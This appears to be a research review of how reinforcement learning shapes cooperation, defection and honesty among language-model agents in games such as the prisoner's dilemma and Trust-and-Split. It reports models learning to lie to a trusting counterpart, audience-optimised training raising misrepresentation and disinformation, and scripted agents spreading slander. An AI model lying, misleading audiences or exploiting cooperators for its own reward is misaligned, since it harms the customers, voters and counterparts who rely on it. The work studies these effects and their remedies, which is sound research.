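In experiments from the 1990s onwards, small neural networks trained on their own reward tended to learn to always defect. Language models might have behaved differently, because they start with cooperative habits learned from people. Piche and colleagues tested this by using multi-agent GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma and the two division games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split.

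All the models ended at the payoffs of mutual defection in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above that level and drifted down to it. In the division games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would before they fell back. The Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and moved straight to greedy claims, so training made them competent at selfish play rather than eroding any successful cooperation.

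The gradient argument explains why the division games have the same outcome. Under their division rule, a larger claim never reduces the claimant's share, whatever the other player claims. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents claimed the maximum of every item, including items they valued less than the other player did.

Neither the fixed length of the games nor a lack of varied opponents seems to be responsible. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length, which have no known last round. They also had agents play some games against earlier versions of themselves, and average payoffs still ended at or near the greedy level (1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 83.5 in Split No-Comm and 29.0 in Trust-and-Split).

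The counterpart affected whether an agent learned to cooperate. Piche and colleagues froze an agent that already reciprocated and trained a new one against it, using the same multi-agent GRPO algorithm and selfish reward as before. The new agent learned to cooperate, which fits the condition on *r*.

It is less clear how quickly cooperation would erode in a commercial model. The experiments used no penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and a very small one in the other games, and the agents trained on one game at a time. Cooperation might erode more slowly if a developer mixed negotiation with many other tasks. But the prisoner's dilemma run took only about six hours on a single GPU, and rewarding each agent for its own result was enough to erode cooperation without anyone having to intend it.

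### Honesty without generosity

In Trust-and-Split, training removed the greedy agents' generosity but not their honesty. They still told each other truthfully which hand they held, and then claimed all ten coins.

The incentives can explain this. When both players claim every coin regardless of what the other says, a lie can't change the split. Own-reward training then doesn't penalize honesty, which may be why the models keep telling the truth.

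An agent gains by lying when its counterpart acts on what it hears. Suppose the counterpart gives up all the coins when it believes it has the losing hand, and claims all of them otherwise. If the agent has the losing hand and claims all the coins, it gets five by telling the truth and ten by lying successfully. With the lie, the agent gains 5 points and the counterpart loses 50. Qwen learned to tell GPT-OSS-120B this kind of lie.

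Honesty and generosity are therefore separate traits that respond to different pressures. A selfish agent loses coins whenever it claims less than it could, but it loses by telling the truth only when a listener would have believed a lie. A developer that checked the greedy agents' messages in self-play would have found them honest but learned little about how they would treat a trusting customer.

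Any attempt to use the agents' honesty has the same problem. A mediator could ask both players for their hands and give the coins to the winner, which would be efficient as long as the players reported truthfully. But because the reports would determine who got the coins, further training on each agent's own reward would start to favour lying. The evidence for honesty also comes from reading the conversations, not from counting true and false messages, so it doesn't show how consistently honest the agents were.

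### Training to win customers, votes and attention

False claims can also spread when agents compete for an audience instead of bargaining with each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages from each real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different personas, who each chose the message they preferred.

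The simplest method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce the message the majority had chosen. A variant called text feedback also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to flag problems in the messages. The table gives the results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50 per cent of the comparisons.

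| Task and problem | Model | Contests won, % | Flagged before training, % | Flagged after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
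| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Problems became more common in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In the other two, both versions of Llama spread less disinformation on social media while winning more readers.

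The gains seen with simulated customers also appeared with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, close to the rate in the simulation.

Deception rose less evenly across training runs than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. In the Llama run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent of messages. The election figures likewise pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

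Some of the changes are also very small in absolute terms. The test set had 1,024 products, so if the model wrote one pitch for each, Llama's increase under text feedback amounts to about three more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance.

Deception sometimes increased with little gain in performance. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen gained less than 0.1 points in sales, but its rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent. Fine-tuning may have made the model less accurate in ways that didn't improve its sales. Comparing it with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help test this, because that model's errors couldn't come from selecting messages the audience liked.

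These results provide little evidence about cooperation between agents. When two sellers compete for one customer's choice, one wins exactly when the other loses, so neither can do anything that benefits both. False claims harm the customers, voters and readers. The experiments do support the broader point that own-reward training can reduce accuracy toward outsiders if the reward doesn't include it.

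The sellers would face a social dilemma if exaggerating also harmed them. If both exaggerated equally, each would still win half the customers, but both might lose from returned goods or damaged reputations. The simulated audience made one choice at a time and could not impose such losses.

### Free-riding by reasoning models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, usually by rewarding correct answers to math or programming problems. These problems involve no other party, so the gradient argument doesn't apply directly. The training could still reduce cooperation if a model that has learned to look for the best answer assumes the best answer is the one that maximizes its own payoff.

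*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with conventional ones in a public goods game. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could sanction one another or a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

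Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Agents couldn't communicate and got a new anonymous label each round, but they could see everyone's earlier contributions and payoffs. The prompt set no goal, so agents can't have been free-riding simply because they were told to maximize points.

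| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less, % | Chose the sanctioning group, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 97.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 70.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 42.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
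| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 28.0 |

The four conventional models at the top never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini did so more than two-thirds of the time, and its groups' contributions eventually fell to zero. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classified the agents' written reasons and found that arguments about equilibrium strategy were 32 percentage points more common in groups where cooperation declined than in groups where it rose.

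High contributions didn't guarantee the highest earnings. GPT-4o contributed 5 fewer tokens than Llama but earned slightly more, 48.1 tokens a round against 46.8. Llama's groups occasionally punished, and GPT-4o's almost never did. Each punishment destroys four tokens between the two agents involved, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, agents earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have earned if everybody had free-ridden without punishing.

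This comparison does not establish the causal claim in the title *Corrupted by Reasoning*. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, while the conventional ones come from three developers. Even GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from OpenAI, may differ in size, training data and preference tuning. Any of these differences could affect cooperation.

The versions of o3-mini come closest to a controlled comparison because they are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Average contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased. Free-riding fell to zero at medium effort and then jumped to 29.5 per cent at high effort, though the jump is uncertain because there was only one high-effort run. The results don't show that cooperation steadily falls as a model reasons more.

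In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado tested models in six games and also found that those with explicit reasoning cooperated less than those without it. But a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its reasoning ability did in Affonso's data, and Claude 3.7 still cooperated in many one-round games after reasoning. Training for reasoning may therefore make free-riding more likely, but not inevitable.

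### The same kind of training with different results

Comparing successive versions of one model gives better evidence about the effects of training on tasks. *COOPSHIFT* includes the SFT version of DeepSeekMath and the version DeepSeek then trained on mathematics with GRPO. Liu and colleagues had each version play copies of itself and showed it forty past rounds.

Mathematical training sharply reduced cooperation. Averaged over the four payoff values, contributions to the public good fell from about 36 to 4 per cent, restraint in the common-pool game from 59 to 22 per cent, and volunteering from 41 to 14 per cent. In the assurance game, where joining is profitable if enough others join, the rate fell only from 82 to 75 per cent. One would expect this pattern if the model now gave more weight to its own payoff, although it had not been trained on games.

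The Nemotron family shows the opposite result. After RLHF, NVIDIA trained the model in four more stages: obeying explicit prompt constraints, mathematics, programming, and repairing software. The table gives average cooperation rates (%) across five games: public goods, common-pool resource, donation, volunteer's dilemma and assurance.

| Latest training stage | One-shot | Two past rounds visible | Forty visible | Change with longer record |
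|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.4 | 53.8 | 46.0 | −7.8 |
| SFT | 39.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 | −9.8 |
| RLHF | 55.9 | 58.3 | 38.6 | −19.7 |
| Instruction following | 67.1 | 64.5 | 53.1 | −11.4 |
| Mathematics | 65.8 | 65.3 | 54.2 | −11.1 |
| Programming | 61.4 | 60.6 | 53.4 | −7.2 |
| Software repair | 62.4 | 62.1 | 52.0 | −10.1 |

Training on instruction following raised cooperation by 11.2 points in single decisions and by 14.5 points in repeated play with forty visible rounds. Later training on mathematics barely changed cooperation, so reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't always produce free-riders. DeepSeekMath's collapse must have depended on something else about the model or its training.

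The later training stages did not remove the sensitivity to history. When Liu and colleagues included the trust game in the average, the base model and the final version cooperated almost equally often with forty rounds visible, at 54.5 and 54.3 per cent. Compared with a short record, this was a drop of 6.4 points for the base model and 10.4 points for the final version. These figures vary by about 3 points between runs and come from one model family, so the final version's larger drop is suggestive at best.

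After instruction-following training, the model cooperated more often but adjusted much less to the payoffs, which could make it easier to exploit. After RLHF, cooperation with forty visible rounds fell by 12.6 points between the most and least favourable payoffs. After instruction-following training, it fell by only 0.8 points. By the end of the programming stage, the drop was 12.6 points again, but cooperation was still high. All these games were self-play, so they don't show how any version would treat a defector.

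These results are consistent with the gradient argument. NVIDIA's rewards depended on constraints, answers and code, and none of them rewarded the model for taking points from another player. Such rewards can raise or lower cooperation in a social dilemma as a side effect, so a developer has to measure cooperation after each training stage. In contrast, training an agent on its own winnings pushes it toward less cooperation unless its counterparts reciprocate.

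### Rewards and demonstrations that favour cooperation

A developer can also change what the reward counts. If an agent earns the sum of both players' points, the gradient in the one-round dilemma is

(5 + *q*) − (2 + 3*q*) = 3 − 2*q*

This is positive for every *q*, so training raises cooperation whatever the counterpart does. It also produces an unconditional cooperator, like the agents Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards, which selfish agents then exploited.

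Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi tried such a reward, which they call utilitarian, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They also tried a deontological reward, which penalizes an agent for defecting against a player that cooperated in the previous round. Suppose the agent is also rewarded for its own points, and the penalty is *m*. After the counterpart cooperates, the gradient is *m* − (1 + *q*), so any penalty above 2 favours cooperation. After the counterpart defects, the penalty doesn't apply, and the agent's own points favour defection. A designer can therefore use the deontological rule to reward cooperation without rewarding generosity to defectors.

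Tennant and colleagues trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that some of the learned strategies carried over to other matrix games, which are games defined by a small payoff table. They also found that moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy an agent had learned earlier. This shows that training an agent on its own reward needn't do permanent damage. But matrix games are very similar to one another, and an agent that has learned which of two actions to pick may not apply the same rule when negotiating in conversation.

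Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more or less prosocial without any reward. Lu, Chen and Hansen, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), computed the choices that a given utility function would recommend and trained a model on them. One function counted only the agent's own payoff, while the other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted as the agent did. Small sets of examples were enough to shift the model towards the behaviour that either function recommended.

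A simple version of the moral utility function shows that such an agent can still be exploitable. Give weight *k* to the payoff the agent would earn if its counterpart made the same choice, and weight 1 − *k* to its actual expected payoff. Choosing outright between the two actions, the agent cooperates if

2*k* > (1 − *k*)(1 + *q*)

An agent cooperates only if its *k* is above 1/3 when the other player is certain to defect, or above 1/2 when the other player is certain to cooperate. An agent with a *k* of 0.4 would therefore cooperate with the defector and defect against the cooperator. With a *k* above 1/2, it would cooperate with both, and the defector could take 5 points from it every round.

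It is unclear how long moral training would last under later training for task reward. Tennant and colleagues used a moral reward to remove selfishness that agents had learned earlier, but a company that buys a morally trained agent and then rewards it for lower prices reverses that order. The agent may start the company's training at 95 per cent cooperation instead of 40, but if its counterparts don't reciprocate, the gradient still points towards defection.

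## Training and rules that make cooperation conditional

Training an agent on its own reward erodes its cooperation unless its counterparts reciprocate, and training it on everyone's combined reward makes it easy to exploit. To avoid both outcomes, a developer needs an agent that cooperates with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors. One way to get this is to change how training assigns credit for the agent's moves. Another is to change the game instead, so that even a selfish agent does better by cooperating. A company can retrain its own agents, but usually only the operator of a marketplace can change the rules under which they interact.

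### Crediting an agent for returning favours

Multi-agent GRPO scores a move by the agent's own reward and treats the counterpart's behaviour as fixed. Piche and colleagues describe an earlier method, LOLA, that also modelled how the counterpart would learn from the agent's moves. Small neural networks trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat. But the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model.

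Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the same aim but requires much less computation. It assumes that the counterpart follows quantal response, choosing actions with higher expected rewards more often. The agent can then encourage helpful actions by rewarding the counterpart for them later.

The method works with advantages. A player's advantage in a round is how much better the player does from that round on than it does on average in comparable games. Write *A*(*t*) for the agent's advantage in round *t* and *B*(*t*) for the counterpart's. GRPO credits the agent's move in round *t* with *A*(*t*). Advantage Alignment credits it with

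*A*(*t*) + βγ*B*(*t*) × [γ*A*(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*(*t* − 2) + …]

Training makes a move more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each part of the formula has a separate job:

- ***A*(*t*)** is the agent's own advantage, which on its own pushes the agent towards defection.
- **The bracket** adds up the agent's past advantages. Since γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count more. The bracket tends to be positive after the counterpart has cooperated and negative after it has defected.
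- ***B*(*t*)** is positive if the counterpart does better than usual in the current round and negative if it does worse.
- **β** sets the strength of the added term. It has nothing to do with the guilt weight in the Fehr–Schmidt model.

The product of the bracket and *B*(*t*) adds credit to moves that help the counterpart when the agent has been doing well. When the agent has been doing badly, the sign flips and the product adds credit to moves that hurt the counterpart.

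A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose both players cooperate half the time, β and γ are both 1, and each advantage counts only one round's points. Each player then averages 2.25 points. If the agent cooperates, its expected payoff is 0.75 below that average and the counterpart's is 1.75 above it. With one past round, the expected credit for cooperating is −0.75 + 1.75 × (the agent's advantage in that past round).

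| Previous round | Agent's past advantage | Credit for cooperating now | Credit for defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.75 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| Only the counterpart cooperated | +2.75 | +4.06 | −4.06 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −2.25 | −4.69 | +4.69 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −2.94 | +2.94 |

The agent gets positive credit for cooperating exactly when its counterpart cooperated in the previous round, so it learns tit-for-tat. Under GRPO, the credit for cooperating would be −0.75 in every row.

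The bracket is empty in the first round, so only the agent's own return counts there, and Advantage Alignment makes no difference in a one-round game. In a longer game, cooperating in the first round increases the agent's return once the counterpart has learned to reciprocate.

When the strength β is zero, the method is the same as multi-agent GRPO. If β is too large, an agent can gain credit by doing badly, because its negative past advantage multiplied by a negative advantage for the counterpart is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest value that reliably kept training away from greedy play. This was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and, in the two division games they tested, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split.

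### Playing against earlier versions

Piche and colleagues made two additions to get the method working with language models. One was to compare each game only with others that used the same random seed, and so had the same item values or hidden hands. Differences in payoff then came from what the players did rather than luck.

They also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. In each training game, the agent played one of these with probability 0.5 and its current self otherwise. An agent that plays only its latest version may learn to handle only that opponent. The buffer takes little storage because each version is a small set of parameters added to the same underlying model.

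To see what each component contributed, they removed one at a time and trained three agents per condition. The table gives average points per round when the agents played against themselves.

| Training method | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without shared seeds | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
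| Without the alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| *Two greedy players* | *1* | *82.5* | *27.5* |

The alignment term was the only component that mattered in all three games. Without it, every run became greedy, even with the buffer. Removing the buffer led to greedy play in Split No-Comm but made little difference in the other two games. Shared seeds mattered in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free conversation make payoffs noisy. In Split No-Comm, the full method's small lead over training without shared seeds could easily be chance, because the full method's results had a standard deviation of 17 points across the three runs.

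### How the trained agents treat their counterparts

In the main experiment, Piche and colleagues trained eight agents per game, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated. An agent that always defected gained at their expense only in the first round. The table shows average points per round in the division games, with the trained agent's points first.

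| Counterpart | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Against defectors, the agents scored 0.5 points below their security level in Split No-Comm and 1.3 points below it in Trust-and-Split. Unconditional cooperators scored much further below it.

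The table also shows why the agents are hard to exploit. In Split No-Comm, a counterpart earns 102.7 points by always cooperating with a trained agent and 86.5 by always defecting. In Trust-and-Split, it earns 37.1 and 30.0. A selfish counterpart that tries both will therefore find that it earns more by cooperating. This helps explain what happened when Piche and colleagues selfishly trained a new agent against these frozen agents. It ended up cooperating, whereas the one they trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to lie. Training a new agent to exploit them is a much harder test than using a scripted defector, though a different learning method might still find a weakness.

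The agents could also forgive. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent claimed coins greedily after its counterpart did, then returned to fair claims when the counterpart did.

A prompt can't easily replace this training. Piche and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model roughly followed tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in either division game.

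### Failures of Advantage Alignment

The trained agents took advantage of unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, a trained agent paired with a cooperator earned 6.5 points more than cooperators earn with each other, and its partner earned 24.8 points less.

Some of this advantage comes from runs in which the method failed. In each division game, two of the eight agents ended up playing greedily. If those two treated cooperators as a constant defector does, the other six would have averaged about 131 points to the cooperators' 114 in Split No-Comm, and about 43 to 44 in Trust-and-Split. By this rough estimate, the successful agents still exploited cooperators in Split No-Comm but split points about equally with them in Trust-and-Split.

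The failed agents eventually began producing faulty language and stopped following the required answer format. A developer could detect this kind of failure before deployment by testing the agent in self-play, where its earnings would be close to the greedy level. The developer could then discard that agent and train another, which takes about 48 hours on one GPU for Trust-and-Split.

The method may also need new settings for each model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, and all three runs broke down after about 400 steps, with increasingly random word choices and malformed answers. They didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so the method might still work there, but so far it has worked only in the Qwen2.5 family.

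All the tests had two players. In a larger group, an agent can't tell from a run of bad results which of its counterparts caused them. Training also requires both the agent's rewards and its counterpart's. A developer has both when an agent plays copies of itself, but a company is unlikely to share its agent's rewards with a rival. After training, the agent has only its own observations.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

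Nobody can retrain a counterpart that belongs to someone else. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested rules under which selfish agents should cooperate anyway. Their benchmark, CoopEval, compares four kinds:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80 per cent probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see how those partners have behaved. In an extended version, they also see how the partners' earlier partners behaved.
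- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them. It announces its plan in advance, and its choices depend on who has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows the row player's points.

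| | Counterpart delegates | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points more if the counterpart also delegates. It guarantees at least 1 point, the security level, so an agent can offer to cooperate without risking exploitation.

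Suppose a contract gives each player who cooperates 3 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each still earns 3. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 + 3 = 3 and the defector gets 5 − 3 = 2. If both defect, each gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 3 points whatever the other player does, while defecting earns at most 2. Any transfer above 2 points makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

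Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of rule can support cooperation among selfish players, although rules that depend on future rounds work only if those rounds are likely enough. Everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under each rule, because players can refuse to delegate or reject every contract. The theory therefore can't predict which rule will work best with real models.

### What the models did under each rule

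CoopEval includes the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in every combination. They told each model to maximize its own points. In the mediation and contract conditions, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and the group played under the winning proposal.

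In one-round games without any of these rules, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80 per cent of the time. Because the prompt told the models to maximize their points, their defection is weak evidence of what they would do with no stated goal.

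The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 100 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which higher-earning models gradually replaced the others.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
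| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Extended reputation | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public goods game. In that game, a single holdout can cause a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates to fail, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate even to the mediator that had won the vote. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". By contrast, most players accepted the winning contract, after which choosing a move was straightforward.

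A group needs only one good contract proposal. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as profitable as withholding, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and for every model except Claude, only 50 to 67 per cent of proposals would have made cooperation stable.

Contracts can also enable exploitation, because an agent that gives too much in a game may also accept a bad agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 point by rejecting the contract and withholding its contribution. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player earns when everyone contributes. These averages are uncertain (±0.62 for Claude and ±0.29 for Qwen), but they fit the researchers' observation that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

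Without any rule, selection removed the more cooperative models, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removed the ones that failed to cooperate, which is encouraging. However, selection acted only on six models whose behaviour stayed fixed. Training a new agent to beat them would be a tougher test, because the agent could find a strategy that none of the six uses. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

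Under these rules, the models mostly justified their choices in terms of their own payoffs and the other players' likely strategies. Good rules can therefore produce cooperation without prosociality. The researchers note that the same rules could also help agents collude against outsiders.

### Why repetition works less well when partners change

The average score falls from 59 with a fixed partner to 32 with changing partners, even though players can see a new partner's record. In theory, a public record should make up for changing partners. If a defector's later partners all refuse to cooperate with it, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs only a 1/2 chance of another round, the same as with a fixed partner.

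This works only if strangers punish the right players. A player that defects to punish a defector gets a defection on its record, and a partner who sees only that record may punish it in turn. With more than two players, everyone has to judge who started a dispute. The models cooperated less with the extended record, even though it should help by showing whom the player was facing, perhaps because they struggled to interpret the extra information.

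The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet, and they defected on 80 to 100 per cent of those who had just defected. They expressed uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of their explanations, and they didn't mention reciprocity, though they occasionally did with fixed partners. In the public goods game and traveler's dilemma, most models defected at high rates in the first round, so many players had a record of defection from the start.

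In the prisoner's dilemma, a higher chance of another round also tended to lower cooperation. As that chance rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the average payoff with the simpler reputation rule fell from 1.54 to 1.32, on a scale where mutual defection scores 1 and mutual cooperation scores 2. Selfish players who understood the incentives should have cooperated more as the chance rose.

### Spreading reputations by gossip

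If a marketplace has no reliable record to show, agents can tell one another how their partners behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine agents in a donation game. In each round, a donor could give up 1 point so that a recipient gained 5. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never give points back to its donor. After each choice, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

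Donors and recipients swap roles in their next games, so a donor with a good name can expect to receive a donation next. If a donation costs *c* and gives *b*, and γ is the value of the next round relative to the current one, a donor who keeps its good name earns

−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + … = (γ*b* − *c*) / (1 − γ²)

A donor who defects and loses its good reputation earns nothing from then on. Donating is therefore in a donor's interest if γ is at least *c*/*b*, which is 0.2 here. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99. They told the agents to care only about their own long-run payoff, and told them either that the game would continue indefinitely or that it would end after 36 rounds. The table shows donation rates as percentages.

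| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |

Gossip raised donations in every model when the game had no known end. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate even without a benefit. Their four reasoning models fit this description, but only two of the four chat models do. The other two stopped donating entirely when the game had a known end.

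These results look much better than the reputation results in CoopEval, but the games differ. A donation here is worth five times what the donor gives up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. The form of the information may matter too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they also told the agents what the numbers meant. Gossip also worked less well for some models in a game where both partners chose at once. In that game, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated 17 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 23 per cent.

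### A greedy agent and two slanderers

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never posted messages. The others gave it less and less as complaints about it accumulated. Its first partners still lost a point each because no one could report it until it had cheated someone. The warnings let later partners respond to the defector's past behavior, whereas direct retaliation such as tit-for-tat would be useless in this game because victims never meet the defector again.

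A harder experiment than the one with a silent defector tested whether gossip can withstand lies. Two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than these two attackers. According to Zhu and colleagues, capable agents checked public reports against their own experience and discounted the false ones.

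This comparison leaves out part of the damage. Regular agents can earn more than the attackers but less than they would have without the slander, because agents who believe a false accusation withhold donations from the accused. Reports are also hard to check when no pair meets twice, because an agent deciding whether to donate to a stranger can only consider whether the accuser has a record of defecting. The attackers also followed a fixed script, whereas an agent trained to damage reputations might behave well at first to become credible. Zhu and colleagues warn that real systems of this kind could unfairly exclude or defame participants.

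### What each approach requires

| Approach | Access to training | Identification of players | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Yes, for one's own agent | Within one repeated game | None |
| Repetition | No | The same partner across rounds | None |
| Reputation or gossip | No | A lasting identity across partners | None, but reports must be mostly reliable |
| Mediation | No | Only who has delegated | A mediator that keeps to its announced plan |
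| Contracts | No | Who signed and what they did | Payments that players can't avoid |

Advantage Alignment suits a company that can train its own agent but does not control the marketplace. The trained agent protects itself against a defector without anyone else's agreement. But it has to meet the same counterpart repeatedly. In a single purchase from an unknown seller, it has no earlier behavior to reciprocate.

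Reputation can support cooperation between players who meet only once, but only if they can't easily change their names. In CoopEval, the models treated newcomers better than partners who had just cooperated, and far better than known defectors. A defector would therefore gain a lot by registering under a new name after each deal. A marketplace could make this harder by charging for registration or verifying who owns each agent.

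Mediation and contracts work even in a single round between strangers, so they are the strongest options where someone can enforce them. Enforcement is demanding because a mediator must be able to act for both sides, and a contract must depend on facts that an outsider can check. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after each round, so a contract could fine a player who lied about its hand. But a buyer's agent that understates its budget may never have to reveal the true figure, in which case a contract could not penalize the lie.

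## What the explanation means for a population of agents

Contracts and mediators can make selfish agents cooperate, but many agents will meet where nobody enforces either. Designers then depend on whatever makes the agents themselves cooperate. That may be noise, concern for others, or a response to wording. These causes lead to different results once hundreds of agents interact, users switch between models, and some agents try to do harm.

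### If cooperation is noise

Errors that depend on payoffs become rarer as agents improve. Suppose two players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma choose by the logit rule and correctly expect each other's cooperation rate. They cooperate 37 per cent of the time when λ, which measures how closely choices follow payoffs, is 0.39, 23 per cent when λ is 1, and 4 per cent when it is 3. Their average earnings fall from 1.97 points to 1.63 and then 1.12. A designer who relied on cooperation that results from such errors would lose it by installing a more capable model.

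Affonso's ten-round games don't show a general decline of this kind, since cooperation rose across generations of Google's models. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Designers still have to plan for mistakes, because any agent can misread a message or send the wrong order.

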